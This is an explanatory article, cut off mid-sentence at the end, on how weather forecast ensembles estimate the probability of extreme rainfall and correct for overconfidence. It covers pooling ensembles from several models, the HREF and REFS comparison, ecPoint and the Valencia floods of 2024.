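# Using forecast ensembles to check overconfident predictions of extreme rainfall

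## What an ensemble rainfall forecast is and what overconfidence means

An ensemble forecast is a set of weather forecasts for the same place and time, which a forecasting centre runs with small, deliberate differences. Meteorologists use the set to estimate how likely an event is, such as a day of extreme rain, and to judge how much to trust any one forecast.

A single run of a weather model might forecast 150 mm of rain tomorrow for a town where 50 mm in a day is unusual. This forecast includes no probability, so the town's flood managers can't tell from it how likely that much rain is. The storm might arrive as forecast, drop its rain 40 km to the east, or never form, and the forecast would be 150 mm in every case. Running the model again from slightly different starting points gives the managers more information. Together these runs form an ensemble, and each run is a member. If 40 of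 50 members put more than 100 mm on the town, most plausible outcomes are very wet. If only two do, the 150 mm forecast is an outlier, worth watching but a poor basis for an evacuation.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

A physics-based weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state and solves the equations of atmospheric motion to predict how that state will change. Forecasting centres build the estimate from satellite, balloon, aircraft and ground station observations, which leave gaps, so the estimate is always slightly wrong.

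How a small error in the starting state grows depends on the weather of the day. *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (Palmer, 2018) explains why. Tim Palmer led the work on ensembles at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that runs one of the leading global models. If the state of the atmosphere X evolves as dX/dt = F(X), a small error δX evolves as dδX/dt = (dF/dX) δX. If F were linear, dF/dX would be constant and errors would grow the same way every day. The atmosphere is nonlinear, so dF/dX varies with X. An error stays small for a week from some starting states but ruins the forecast within a day or two from others. A model with a good average record can therefore still fail badly on a particular day. Palmer's example is the storm that struck southern England in October 1987, which forecasters still failed to predict hours before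 it arrived. He argues that a finer model grid does not solve this problem and may make it worse, because the model then resolves more of the instability that amplifies the error.

The model is the other source of error. It divides the atmosphere into grid cells and cannot simulate anything much smaller than a cell, so it represents thunderstorm updraughts, cloud droplets and turbulence with approximate formulas called parametrisations. Two reasonable formulas can give quite different amounts of rain for the same moist air.

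An ensemble samples both kinds of error. ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble* describes the current system, which has 50 members with altered starting states and physics, plus an unaltered control member. All run on a grid of about 9 km, out to 15 days. Learning to alter the starting state sensibly took years of research. When ECMWF's Tony Hollingsworth added random noise to the starting conditions in 1979, the model smoothed the noise away and the forecasts barely differed. ECMWF later turned to patterns of error that it calculates will grow quickly.

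Altering the starting states was not enough either. Palmer recalls that the early members were somewhat too alike by day 7 in the middle latitudes, and much too alike by day 3 in the tropics. Larger changes at the start would have corrected day 7 but pushed the members too far apart on the first days. To solve this, ECMWF began in 1998 to apply random adjustments to the parametrised processes while the model runs. Leutbecher and Palmer note in a review of the field that the sources of uncertainty are themselves uncertain, so how large all these changes should be remains partly a matter of judgement.

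### From theory to daily use

The idea is almost as old as computer forecasting. *Roots of ensemble forecasting* (Lewis, 2005) traces it to the early 1950s, when the meteorologist Eric Eady first objected to forecasts that ignored errors in the starting state. Philip Thompson estimated in 1957 that a forecast could be no better than a random guess beyond about a week, and Edward Lorenz put the limit at about two weeks in 1969. In *Stochastic dynamic prediction* (1969), Edward Epstein kept the laws of motion deterministic but gave the starting state a probability distribution, then asked how the distribution evolves. The exact equation for this is far too large to solve for a realistic atmosphere. As a practical substitute, Cecil Leith proposed in 1974 drawing a limited number of starting states at random and running the model from each.

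The UK Met Office started a real-time ensemble of seven forecasts for the month ahead in November 1985. Many meteorologists saw no need for an ensemble in forecasts of a few days, because they expected better models to eliminate the occasional failure. Others wanted a prediction of how accurate each forecast would be. Palmer thought this wasn't enough. Before the 1987 storm, a notice that the forecast of a fairly quiet day might contain large errors would not have warned anyone of hurricane-force gusts, whereas some members of a good ensemble could have included the storm.

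Barkmeijer, Buizza and colleagues (2013), in *20 years of ensemble prediction at ECMWF*, date the centre's first ensemble to 24 November 1992. According to ECMWF, it had 33 members on a grid of about 210 km and ran three times a week. The US National Meteorological Center followed on 7 December with 14 forecasts a day. It had no extra computer time, so it used a coarser grid to make room for the additional members. Tracton and Kalnay (1993), in *Operational Ensemble Prediction at the National Meteorological Center*, describe the test that justified this choice. They ran 39 consecutive ten-day forecasts in which the grid spacing doubled from 105 to 210 km after day five. The coarser model ran about nine times faster, with a negligible loss of skill for the average pressure pattern of days 6 to 10. The test measured broad circulation patterns, so it is weak evidence about forecasts of heavy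 rain, which a coarse grid degrades much more.

ECMWF ran a separate high-resolution single forecast for three decades. According to its *Forecaster User Guide*, it dropped that name in May 2026, and the equivalent run is now the ensemble's control member. The control is more accurate on average than any one altered member, but it may not be on a given day, and it provides no information about its own uncertainty.

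### Reading a probability from the members

If 12 of the 50 members forecast more than 100 mm of rain for the town, the simplest estimate of the probability is 12/50, or 24%. This is an exceedance probability, the forecast chance that rainfall will exceed a stated amount in a stated place and period.

Using this count as a probability relies on the strong assumption that the real atmosphere behaves like a 51st draw from the same distribution as the 50 members. Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues (2017) explain that, in a reliable system, the truth can be treated as one more member. If every member has the same fault, such as a parametrisation that triggers storms too late in the day, the real outcome comes from a different distribution and the 24% estimate may be far off.

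Fifty members are also a small sample. If the true chance of more than 100 mm is 24%, the share of members above 100 mm has a standard deviation of √(0.24 × 0.76 / 50), or about 6 percentage points, so another 50 equally good members could easily give 18% or 30%. The problem is worse for rare events. If the true chance is 2%, the probability that all 50 members miss the event is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. For this reason, ECMWF's *Consideration of Probability* advises forecasters not to treat an event as impossible just because no member contains it, and suggests that a chance of 1–2% may be appropriate.

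Forecasters also can't tell from the percentage what kind of weather is behind it. A 24% chance might come from scattered thunderstorms, any of which could hit the town, or from one broad band of rain that may stall before it arrives. They have to look at the individual ensemble members to find out which.

### Calibration, sharpness, spread and overconfidence

Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, call a forecasting method calibrated if events with a forecast probability p occur with relative frequency p. To check this for the town, one would collect all the days on which the forecast chance of more than 100 mm was 24% and see whether the rain passed 100 mm on about 24% of them. A single day's outcome cannot show whether the forecasts are calibrated. Since one town may see 100 mm only once in several decades, meteorologists have to pool forecasts from many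 places and years to make this check.

Sharpness describes how narrow the forecast distribution is, whether or not it is right. A forecaster who gave the town's long-run rainfall frequencies every day would be calibrated over the years but no help on any particular morning. Gneiting and Raftery's group therefore count a method as sharp if its prediction intervals are shorter, on average, than those from such long-run frequencies. Before a big storm, a useful forecast interval might still be much wider than the town's usual one, running from 40 to 160 mm instead of from zero to perhaps 15 mm. The gain in sharpness comes from the many days on which the forecast can confidently rule out rain. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) argue in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that a forecaster should be as sharp as possible, subject to being calibrated.

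The spread of an ensemble is how much its members differ from one another, usually measured by their standard deviation. If members for the town range from 90 to 110 mm the spread is small, and if they range from 5 to 180 mm it is large. If the observed rainfall is like one more member drawn from a distribution with variance σ², the squared error of the average of n members is σ²(1 + 1/n) in the long run, which for 50 members is only 2% above σ². The typical error of the ensemble average should therefore match the typical spread over many forecasts. On any one day the two can differ. Tracton and Kalnay point out that a particular forecast is an arbitrary draw from the distribution, so it can turn out well even when the spread is large.

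An ensemble forecast is overconfident when its probabilities are too near 0 or 1, which happens when its members' spread is smaller than its typical error. Overconfidence can make a forecaster too sure that an extreme will come, risking a false alarm, or too sure that it will not, risking a missed flood. Suppose for simplicity that the forecast amounts follow a bell curve, and that the ensemble's spread is 10 mm although its past errors have typically been 40 mm. If the ensemble's average is 110 mm, the chance of passing 100 mm is 84% based on the spread but only 60% based on past errors. If the average is 60 mm, the chance is about 1 in 30,000 based on the spread but 16% based on past errors.

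Ensembles often have too little spread. ECMWF tells forecasters that low probabilities are often too low and high probabilities often too high, though this guidance is about forecast probabilities in general, not extreme rain. Palmer shows results from a 20-member, short-range ensemble that US researchers tested in 2016 on strong radar echoes, a sign of intense rain. The members were far too alike.

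The floods near Valencia on 29 October 2024 show the danger of giving extreme rain too low a probability. ECMWF's *Point Rainfall (from "ecPoint")* tracks the ensemble's probability of more than 150 mm between 06 and 18 UTC that day. The probability rose unevenly up to the forecast that started at noon on 28 October, then dropped sharply in the forecast that started at midnight, six hours before the period began. ECMWF concedes that the drop could have misled users into withholding warnings. The ensemble gave zero probability to more than 300 mm, but the gauge at Chiva, inland from the city, recorded 348 mm. One event cannot prove that an ensemble is overconfident, since events with low probabilities sometimes happen. The comparison is also uneven, because a gauge measures rain at a point and the ensemble forecasts the average over a grid cell.

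### Why rain is harder than temperature

That mismatch hardly matters for temperature, which changes little over 10 km on level ground, but rain is patchy. ECMWF gives the example of 12-hour radar rainfall totals in Northern Ireland in July 2018, when flash floods occurred. Within one cell of the ensemble's grid, totals averaged about 17 mm but ranged from about 2 mm to about 60 mm. A perfect member would have forecast 17 mm, probably too little on its own to suggest a flash flood. In southern Spain the same year, 12-hour totals within a single cell ranged from zero to about 350 mm. On the day of the Valencia floods, the gauge in the city itself recorded 1 mm.

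Rainfall is also zero most of the time in most places, so its distribution, unlike temperature's, has a spike at zero. Models reproduce this spike poorly. ECMWF finds that gauges record no rain much more often than the ensemble forecasts none in a grid cell. Part of the difference is inevitable, since a cell counts as wet when rain falls anywhere in it.

The distribution has a long upper tail above the spike, because most wet days bring a few millimetres of rain and a very few bring a hundred or more. A bell curve describes temperature errors fairly well, but it fits rainfall poorly, and worst in the tail, which contains the amounts that cause floods. The tail's shape is also hard to estimate because there are few past cases.

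Many of the storms that produce extreme rainfall are smaller than the grid cells of forecast models. A thunderstorm's updraught may be only a few kilometres across, so a model with a 9 km grid has to approximate it with a parametrisation. Palmer expects global models to simulate deep storms directly only at a grid spacing of about 1 km. Small storms are also easy to misplace. If a model forecasts the right storm 30 km from where it occurs, the error is small on a map, but the forecast is completely wrong for the town the storm hits.

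Measurements and estimates of how much rain fell differ depending on the source. Gauges measure rain directly, but each one covers an area the size of a dinner plate, and in much of the world they stand far apart. Weather radar covers whole regions by estimating rain rates from the strength of echoes from raindrops, but these estimates are unreliable in some kinds of storm and behind mountains. Satellites estimate rain from cloud temperatures and microwave signals, including over oceans and countries without radar, but they are even less accurate. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining old observations with short forecasts from a physics-based model. The main one, ECMWF's ERA5, has no gaps, but over most of the world its rainfall comes from those short forecasts rather than from measurements.

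ERA5 is also the main training data for learned models, which use machine learning to predict from past weather instead of solving the equations of motion. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, report that ECMWF has run a learned ensemble of 51 members alongside its physics-based one since July 2025. The learned ensemble produces forecasts about ten times faster and uses roughly a thousandth of the energy. Its first operational version had a grid spacing of about 30 km, so each cell covered about eleven times the area of a cell in the physics-based ensemble.

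## Choosing and combining ensembles

Forecasters can consult more than ECMWF's two ensembles before a heavy storm. Weather services also combine ensembles from several countries, run regional ensembles on grids fine enough to simulate thunderstorms, reuse their own earlier runs, and mix physics-based members with machine-learned ones. These options sample different kinds of error, so they go wrong in different ways.

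### One global model

ECMWF's main ensemble comes from a single model with altered starting states and physics. Kocsis and Baran treat its 50 altered members as statistically indistinguishable, which is convenient because every member gets equal weight. The forecasts cover the whole world and come from one consistent system, so statisticians can learn its typical errors.

The disadvantage is that all 50 members share most of the model. Random adjustments strengthen or weaken the effects of its thunderstorm formulas, but every member uses the same formulas. If these tend to start storms too late in the day, nearly every member will have storms that start too late, and the members will agree because they share that error.

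ECMWF also has to choose between more members and a finer grid. Halving the grid spacing means four times as many columns of air and about twice as many time steps, so each run takes roughly eight times as much computing. For forecasts up to 46 days ahead, ECMWF runs 101 members on a 36 km grid. That is about twice as many members as in its 15-day ensemble, but each grid cell covers 16 times the area.

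### Pooling ensembles from several centres

The North American Ensemble Forecast System (NAEFS) combines the Canadian and American global ensembles for forecasts up to 16 days ahead. The weather services of Canada, the United States and Mexico launched it in November 2004. In its 2016 configuration, each ensemble supplied 20 members per run, and the combined products used a one-degree grid (about 110 km). The Canadian and American services use different models and methods of altering the starting state, so their members can differ in ways that members from a single centre cannot.

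A little arithmetic shows why this counters overconfidence. Take two ensembles of equal size, each with variance s², whose averages are d apart. The pooled average lies halfway between them, at a distance of d/2 from each. The pooled variance is the variance within each ensemble plus the square of this distance:

pooled variance = s² + d²/4

Suppose that both ensembles have a spread of 10 mm for the town, but one averages 110 mm and the other 60 mm. The pooled variance is 100 + 50²/4 = 725, which gives a spread of 27 mm. If each ensemble follows a bell curve, as in the earlier example, the first gives an 84% chance of more than 100 mm and the second almost no chance, so the pool gives 42%. This intermediate probability is reasonable because at least one of the two confident forecasts must be badly wrong, and the forecaster can't tell which.

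Pooling adds spread only when the models disagree. If both ensembles average 110 mm, d is zero and the pooled ensemble is as narrow as the two it combines. Unlike inflating every forecast by a fixed factor, pooling widens the forecast on the days when the choice of model matters.

How far this corrects overconfidence depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose that each ensemble's average has a typical error of e, with no systematic bias, and that the correlation between the two errors is ρ. Over many days, the average of d² is 2e²(1 − ρ), so the average pooled variance is s² + e²(1 − ρ)/2. The mean squared error of the pooled average is e²(1 + ρ)/2. With a spread of 10 mm and a typical error of 40 mm, as in the overconfident ensemble described earlier, the results are:

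| Correlation between the two models' errors | Pooled spread | Typical error of the pooled average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 mm | 28 mm |
| 0.5 | 22 mm | 35 mm |
| 0.8 | 16 mm | 38 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 40 mm |

When the errors are independent, pooling nearly eliminates the overconfidence by both increasing the spread and reducing the error. When the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the pooled ensemble is still severely overconfident.

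Pooling can also make the spread too wide. If each ensemble already had the correct spread of 40 mm and the correlation between their errors were 0.5, the pooled spread would be 45 mm but the typical error only 35 mm, so the probabilities would be too cautious. Forecasters therefore have to check a pooled ensemble against past events, as they would any other ensemble.

### When pooling fails

Models share errors for several reasons. Weather centres exchange observations, so if satellites measure a plume of moisture over an ocean badly, it may be too dry in every centre's starting state. Several models may also use similar formulas for the same process. Learned models can share errors through their training data. If ERA5 underestimates the heaviest rain in some region, two models trained on it may do the same, so their agreement adds little evidence.

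Adding a poor model can also make a good model's forecast worse. Suppose two models have independent errors, typically 20 mm for one and 60 mm for the other. Their average has a typical error of 32 mm, which is worse than the good model alone. With independent errors, an equal mix beats the better model only if the worse model's error is less than about 1.7 times as large. Giving the good model 90% of the weight would cut the typical error to 19 mm, only slightly better than using the good model alone. The weights have to be estimated from past cases, and there are few of these for extreme rain.

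### Reusing earlier runs

A time-lagged ensemble pools forecasts for the same time from successive model runs. A centre that runs its model every six hours already has several forecasts for tomorrow afternoon, so pooling them takes almost no extra computing. Each run starts from a new estimate of the atmosphere's state, so the differences between runs reflect uncertainty about the starting conditions.

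A lagged ensemble also changes less abruptly from one run to the next. Before the Valencia floods, ECMWF's probability of more than 150 mm of rain dropped sharply in the final run. Pooling that run with the one from twelve hours earlier would have made the drop smaller. When a sudden change improves the forecast, though, the older members delay it. The older runs are also less accurate on average, and because they come from the same model, they don't help reveal its faults.

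### Fine-grid ensembles: HREF and REFS

Models with a grid spacing of about 3 km can simulate the larger thunderstorms directly, including how they organise into the slow-moving clusters that cause many flash floods. These models need so much computing power that ensembles of them are limited to one region, a few days and a few members.

The High-Resolution Ensemble Forecast (HREF) was the main American example from its experimental beginnings until November 2026. It was an ensemble of opportunity, meaning the US National Weather Service assembled it from models it already ran for other reasons. Its ten members were the latest run and an older run of each of five models, and it gave forecasts up to 48 hours ahead.

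Its replacement is the Rapid Refresh Ensemble Forecast System (REFS), which Pyle (2026) describes in *RRFS/REFS Webinar*. REFS has a control run and five altered runs of a single new model, the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS). The altered runs begin from different starting states and take the weather at the edges of their domain from different members of a global ensemble. The formulas for clouds and turbulence also vary among the runs. REFS adds the same six runs from six hours earlier and two runs of an older model, the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), giving it 14 members over the contiguous United States. Its forecasts extend to 60 hours.

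The change took effect on 3 November 2026, when the new model debuted, according to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026), the weather service's parent agency. HREF ended the same day. Pyle explains that several of the old models covered similar areas at about the same grid spacing, and that maintaining them took staff and computing time away from newer work.

Forecasters still disagree about whether ending HREF was wise for storm forecasting. Gerard (2026), in *Incredible rainfall causes flash flooding that leaves 2 dead in Florida*, sees valid reasons for concern. HREF combined models that differed in their basic design, whereas REFS depends mostly on one. Still, Gerard has found REFS an excellent tool in recent months. Ending HREF also stopped forecasts from Nadocast, a machine-learning system for severe thunderstorms that had trained on HREF's output and used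 it every day.

### The 2024 flash-flood experiment

The National Weather Service had tested the exchange two years earlier in the Flash Flood and Intense Rainfall Experiment (FFaIR), which its Weather Prediction Center runs each summer so that forecasters and researchers can try out new tools. *2024 Flash Flood and Intense Rainfall (FFaIR) Final Report*, by Trojniak and Correia, describes five weeks of trials between 10 June and 2 August. The organisers randomly assigned participants to either HREF or REFS and hid the other ensemble from them. Each day both groups mapped the risk of flash floods and forecast the heaviest six-hour rain in a selected area.

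The comparison was imperfect because each group had an extra experimental system that the other lacked. REFS was also incomplete so often that the organisers had to use past cases on nine of the 25 days. When a member failed, REFS took two further cycles to recover because it depends on earlier runs.

Most of the published results concern the ensembles, not the two groups' forecasts. Participants compared each ensemble's probabilities of more than 1 inch (25 mm) and more than 5 inches (127 mm) of rain in six hours with gauge-adjusted radar estimates. The probabilities are neighbourhood probabilities, which count heavy rain anywhere within about 40 km of a point.

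REFS's faults depended on the time of day. For rain between 00 and 06 UTC, which is evening and early night in the central United States, participants mostly rated HREF's 1-inch probabilities as good and REFS's as too low, except in REFS's latest run. For rain between 18 and 00 UTC, when afternoon storms peak, they most often rated REFS's 5-inch probabilities as too high.

Trojniak and Correia trace this to the REFS members, which tended to suppress storms that started after about 21 or 22 UTC. On 25 June 2024, heavy rain fell on northern Wisconsin, but HREF forecast it in southern Wisconsin and REFS missed it altogether. Forecasters using HREF would have seen the strongest signal over the wrong counties, but they would at least have known that such a storm was possible. When storms were under way before the afternoon peak, as on 21 and 22 June, REFS did as well as HREF or better.

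The cloud formulas caused another shared error. Three of the six RRFS configurations used the same set, and all three forecast hourly totals above about 1.5 inches (38 mm) too often. Each sometimes produced 10 inches (254 mm) or more in an hour. If only those three exceed a threshold, the 50% agreement among RRFS members may mainly reflect the choice of formulas.

The scores for daily rainfall were closer. Trojniak and Correia tested maps that average the members' patterns but keep realistic peak amounts. HREF's maps generally caught more of the observed heavy rain and REFS's had fewer false alarms, so their overall scores were similar. HREF caught more heavy rain partly because it forecast too much of it. At 2 inches (51 mm) in 24 hours, its map showed between 2 and 2.5 times the area observed, compared with 1.25 times for REFS.

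REFS also gave probabilities above 40% more often than HREF. Trojniak and Correia suspect that REFS's spread was too small, although its finer output grid could have had the same effect. Counting how often each probability appears can't show whether the spread was too small, because a calibrated ensemble may also give high probabilities often if the events happen as often as forecast. But participants' remarks support the suspicion. One described REFS's probabilities as "much tighter focused with sharper gradients" and recalled local heavy rain that REFS had missed while HREF showed widespread low probabilities.

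The experiment also shows why a centre might keep a model with modest average scores. HREF included the NAM nest, which last had a major upgrade in 2017. Participants usually scored its rainfall forecasts across the country below those of the HRRR. But in 129 heavy-rain cases, it typically detected more of the rain than the newer models, especially at longer lead times. Because its errors differed from theirs, it could forecast heavy rain that they missed.

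At the end of their week, 58% of survey respondents expected that replacing HREF with REFS would make forecasts slightly worse, 4% expected much worse forecasts, and about 8% expected a slight improvement. These were impressions from a single week, and some participants knew HREF well but barely knew REFS. Trojniak and Correia recommended more testing instead of adoption.

According to Pyle, the 2025 evaluation found that RRFS and REFS were comparable to the existing fine-grid models for most weather variables and had skill in identifying heavy rain up to three days ahead. It also found that RRFS forecast too much rain in heavy events and that REFS still had less spread than HREF for many variables. NOAA hopes to reduce the excessive rain by rebuilding the model around a different core, the part that solves the equations of motion, with a first version in 2028. Until then, a forecaster who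 gets a very high or very low probability from REFS has reason to check another model, especially for storms that may form in the evening.

### Pooling physics-based and learned members

A learned ensemble should complement a physics-based one if it makes different mistakes. NOAA began running a combination of the two, the Hybrid Global Ensemble Forecast System (HGEFS), in December 2025, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). As far as NOAA knows, it was the first weather service to put such a combination into daily use. HGEFS combines 31 members of the physics-based Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS) with 31 members of a learned ensemble, AIGEFS, and runs four times a day to ten days ahead.

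Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) report in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* that HGEFS consistently beat both ensembles it combines, GEFS and AIGEFS, across the major atmospheric variables, including temperature near the ground, wind and conditions higher up. It did better on several measures, such as the error of the ensemble average and the match between spread and error. The learned AIGEFS members use about 9% of the computing time of GEFS at the same resolution, so doubling the ensemble added little computing time.

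Size alone can't explain much of the gain, because going from 31 to 62 members lowers the squared error of a reliable ensemble's average by only about 1.6%. Any larger gain has to come from differences between the two models. NOAA's accounts of how well the learned half, AIGEFS, performs on its own are inconsistent. In the launch announcement, reproduced in Ocean News' *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, NOAA credits AIGEFS with 18 to 24 hours of extra forecast skill over GEFS in one place and with comparable skill in another.

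None of the results in Wang and colleagues' summary or the launch announcement concerns rain. HGEFS forecasts rainfall on a grid of about 28 km, and Shi (2026) shows that NOAA plots rainfall scores for AIGFS, its single learned forecast. But scores for a single forecast cannot show whether the pooled probabilities are better. HGEFS improves forecasts of hurricane tracks, but it forecasts hurricane intensity, the closest of the reported measures to a local extreme, less well than GEFS alone. The weaker intensity forecasts look like the result of dilution by weaker members. Extreme rain also depends on small, intense structures, so the gains for temperature and wind may not extend to it.

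The two halves also share some sources of error despite their different methods. According to Wang and colleagues, the learned members begin from the same altered starting states as GEFS, so an error common to those states affects all 62 members. The learned members use different model weights, the numbers a learned model adjusts during training. NOAA saved these weights at several points while retraining GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, on its own analyses of the atmosphere. Versions from one training process may behave much alike, and the launch announcement says developers are still improving the learned ensemble's range of outcomes. GraphCast was originally trained on ERA5, so the learned members also inherit ECMWF's faults. For pooling, this is better than inheriting GEFS's faults, since the two sets may differ.

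### How many members are enough

Pooling ensembles and reusing earlier runs also give forecasters more members, which matters most for rare events. The table extends the earlier calculations for 50 members to other ensemble sizes. It gives the chance that every member misses an event with a true probability of 2%, and the standard error of an estimate when the true probability is 20%.

| Ensemble | Members | Output grid | Range | Chance that no member has a 2% event | Standard error at a true chance of 20% |
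|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HREF (ended November 2026) | 10 | 5 km | 48 hours | 82% | 13 points |
| REFS | 14 | 3 km | 60 hours | 75% | 11 points |
| NAEFS (2016) | 40 | about 110 km | 16 days | 45% | 6.3 points |
| ECMWF, medium range | 50 | 9 km | 15 days | 36% | 5.7 points |
| HGEFS | 62 | about 28 km | 10 days | 29% | 5.1 points |
| ECMWF, extended range | 101 | 36 km | 46 days | 13% | 4.0 points |

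These figures assume that the members are independent draws from the correct distribution. Lagged members of one model are not independent, so HREF and REFS do worse here than their size suggests. Counting heavy rain anywhere within 40 km helps them, because that is more likely than heavy rain at one point.

The table also shows that the ensembles best able to simulate a flash flood have the fewest members. When REFS gives a probability of 20%, sampling error alone makes 10% or 30% quite plausible. A forecaster who wants a 95% chance that at least one member will contain an event with a 2% probability needs 149 members. Estimating that probability with a standard error of half a percentage point takes nearly 800 members. Physics-based ensembles of this size take too much computing power for daily use, but learned ensembles can be this large.

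Adding members to an ensemble reduces only the sampling error. Suppose the true chance of more than 100 mm of rain in the town is 20%, but a model's formulas make such storms too rare, so each member has only a 5% chance of producing one. With 50 members, the estimate would typically fall between 2% and 8%. With 1,000 members, it would typically fall between 4.3% and 5.7%, which is still about 15 points too low.

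## Defining the event and reading its probability

Forecasters can get a probability by counting ensemble members only after they have defined the event. "A 20% chance of extreme rain" leaves out how much rain, over what area and in what period. Changing any of these can change the percentage several-fold.

### Threshold, area and period

In *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, Baggio and Muzy (2026) define an event at a single site using the weather variable there, Y, and a threshold, Y*. The event has the value 1 if Y ≥ Y* at the chosen lead time, and 0 otherwise. The forecast probability is the chance that the value will be 1, given what the forecaster knows now.

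For rainfall, the definition of Y must also include a time period. If a storm drops 60 mm on the town before midnight and 60 mm after it, the town receives 120 mm in a few hours, but neither calendar day passes 100 mm. A forecast of almost no chance of 100 mm on either day would be correct, and the town would still flood. Overlapping periods reduce this problem. For example, ECMWF issues some of its rainfall products for 12-hour periods that start every six hours.

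The area matters at least as much. In *Radar Maxima*, Hess (2025) of the German weather service compared 14 years of hourly rainfall at 399 stations with radar estimates for the area within 40 km of each station. The table gives the average time between events.

| Rain in one hour | At the station's gauge | Over at least 5% of the circle | Over at least 1% of the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 4.4 months | 1.6 months | 17 days |
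| 25 mm | 4.3 years | 4.3 years | 4.3 months |
| 40 mm | 30 years | 41 years | 2.5 years |

An hour with 25 mm of rain is about twelve times as frequent over 1% of the circle (roughly 50 km²) as at the gauge in its centre. An hour with 40 mm is rarer over 5% of the circle than at a single gauge, because such intense bursts usually cover less than 5% of it. A forecast of "25 mm in an hour in the area" could refer to any of the three columns.

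For a flood, the area where rainfall needs to be forecast may not include the town at risk. On 29 October 2024, the gauge in the city of Valencia caught almost no rain, but rain that fell inland caused catastrophic flooding, mainly south of the city. *Extreme precipitation in Spain's Valencia region*, by Gascón, Magnusson and colleagues, puts the death toll at 232 or more. A very low probability of heavy rain in the city would have been correct but useless to its flood managers, who needed a probability for the land upstream.

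### Fixed amounts, percentiles and return periods

A fixed threshold such as 100 mm suits users who know how much water a drain or dam can take, but it doesn't account for what is extreme locally. ECMWF's *Extreme forecast index* notes that in July, a 30% chance of more than 20 mm in six hours would be extreme in Cairo but not in New Delhi.

A percentile threshold adapts to the site. Baggio and Muzy set theirs at the amount that a site exceeds with a small probability p in its long-run distribution. Percentiles of daily rainfall can sound more extreme than they are, since a site exceeds its 99th percentile on three or four days a year.

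A return period expresses the same idea in years. Pillosu, Hewson and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the scale gap*, rank N daily totals from the largest down and assign the m-th largest a return period of

T = N / (365 × m) years

The corresponding percentile is 100 × (1 − m/N), so the ten-year total is the 99.9726th percentile of daily rainfall. A 20-year gauge record contains 7,300 days, and its ten-year total is the second-wettest day, so one exceptional storm can change it a lot. When Pillosu and colleagues resampled the records, the ten-year total was well constrained at only about 70% of locations. A given decade has about a 63% chance of at least one ten-year event, and some decades have several.

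Return periods are easy to compare across a map, so forecasters can see where the forecast is unusual. An index called EPIX converts forecast rain into return periods and then checks whether the rare totals form a coherent area. According to ECMWF, it flagged the Valencia rainfall at least three days ahead, but one success is not enough to estimate how often it raises false alarms.

### What one gauge can catch

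Even a perfect forecast of a grid cell's average understates the rain in the cell's wettest spots, as the Northern Ireland example showed. Pillosu and colleagues measured this gap around the world by comparing the distribution of daily rainfall at 4,546 gauges from 2000 to 2019 with the distributions in four ECMWF datasets. Three contain grid-cell averages: a ten-member version of ERA5 on a 62 km grid, ERA5 itself at 31 km, and reforecasts (forecasts for past dates made with a recent model) at 18 km. The fourth, ERA5-ecPoint, converts ERA5's averages into a range of likely gauge totals.

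On the wet west coast of North America, ten-year daily totals reach 500 mm at the gauges but seldom exceed 125 mm in the three grid-cell datasets. In the wettest parts of Europe, including the Alps and the Mediterranean coast, the totals reach 300–500 mm at the gauges and stay below about 100 mm in the grid-cell datasets. On the south coast of the Arabian Peninsula, they reach 200 mm at the gauges, 80 mm in the grid-cell datasets and 150 mm in ERA5-ecPoint.

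A finer grid only partly reduces the difference between modelled and gauge rainfall. The 18 km reforecasts came closer to the gauges in Europe, but over the Amazon they produced only half the extremes of the two coarser datasets. Pillosu and colleagues also cite earlier work at ECMWF showing that going from 18 km to 9 km adds little to the largest totals, so the same caution applies to ECMWF's current 9 km ensemble.

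ecPoint learns the relationship between cells and gauges from past cases. ECMWF takes a year of short-range control forecasts and compares each with the gauge totals inside the same grid cell, recording the error as a fraction of the forecast. It sorts the cases by weather type, using variables such as the share of rain from thunderstorms, the wind that steers the storms and the energy available to them. In steady, widespread rain with strong winds, the errors cluster around a central value, so the cell average is a fair guide to any gauge. In slow-moving thunderstorms, most gauges catch less than the average and a few catch far more. ECMWF then converts each member's total into 100 possible gauge totals for its weather type. With 51 members, this gives 5,100 values per cell, which ECMWF condenses into 99 percentiles.

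The two corrections can work in opposite directions. Hewson's *Point Rainfall Update* gives dry air near the ground as a case where the model forecasts too much rain, so ecPoint reduces the total before spreading it out. It also tends to cut extreme totals that appear in only one or two members, while raising the high percentiles overall. Before the Valencia flood, the raw ensemble gave no chance of more than 300 mm in 12 hours, but the ecPoint probability rose steadily from run to run.

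In the global comparison, ERA5-ecPoint closely matched the rainfall distribution at about 30 times as many gauges as ERA5 did. The test favours ecPoint because its developers fitted it to gauge reports. It also compares 20-year distributions, so a dataset could do well even if its extremes fell on the wrong days.

Storm Vaia, which flooded parts of Italy on 28 October 2018, can be used to check ecPoint's calibration on a single day. Gauges in the north-east recorded 300–400 mm, while the three grid-cell datasets peaked at 100, 150 and 200 mm, from coarsest to finest. If ecPoint were calibrated, about 1% of gauges should have exceeded its 99th percentile. About 1% did in northern Italy, but 6% did in the centre and south, mainly along the coasts, because the underlying model often fails to carry storms from the sea onto land.

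ecPoint also makes the extremes too large in the Rockies, the Andes and western China. Gauges in high mountains stand mostly in the valleys, so there is little to train it on. It can't create rain, either. If a member is dry in a cell, all 100 of its gauge totals are zero.

### Counting members at a cell and in a neighbourhood

When thunderstorms are likely, counting members cell by cell often gives low probabilities everywhere, because each member puts its storm in a slightly different place. On 27 June 2024, radar measured up to 92 mm in one hour over Germany. Hess examined the German 20-member ensemble, which has a 2.2 km grid, in a run that started three hours before that hour. The ensemble average peaked at 18 mm, and the probability of even 10 mm did not exceed 65% in any cell.

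Forecasters can allow for displaced storms by including cells within some radius of the town. The two ways to do this estimate different probabilities. Let N be the number of members and M the number of cells within the radius.

The neighbourhood maximum probability counts a member if it passes the threshold in any of the M cells:

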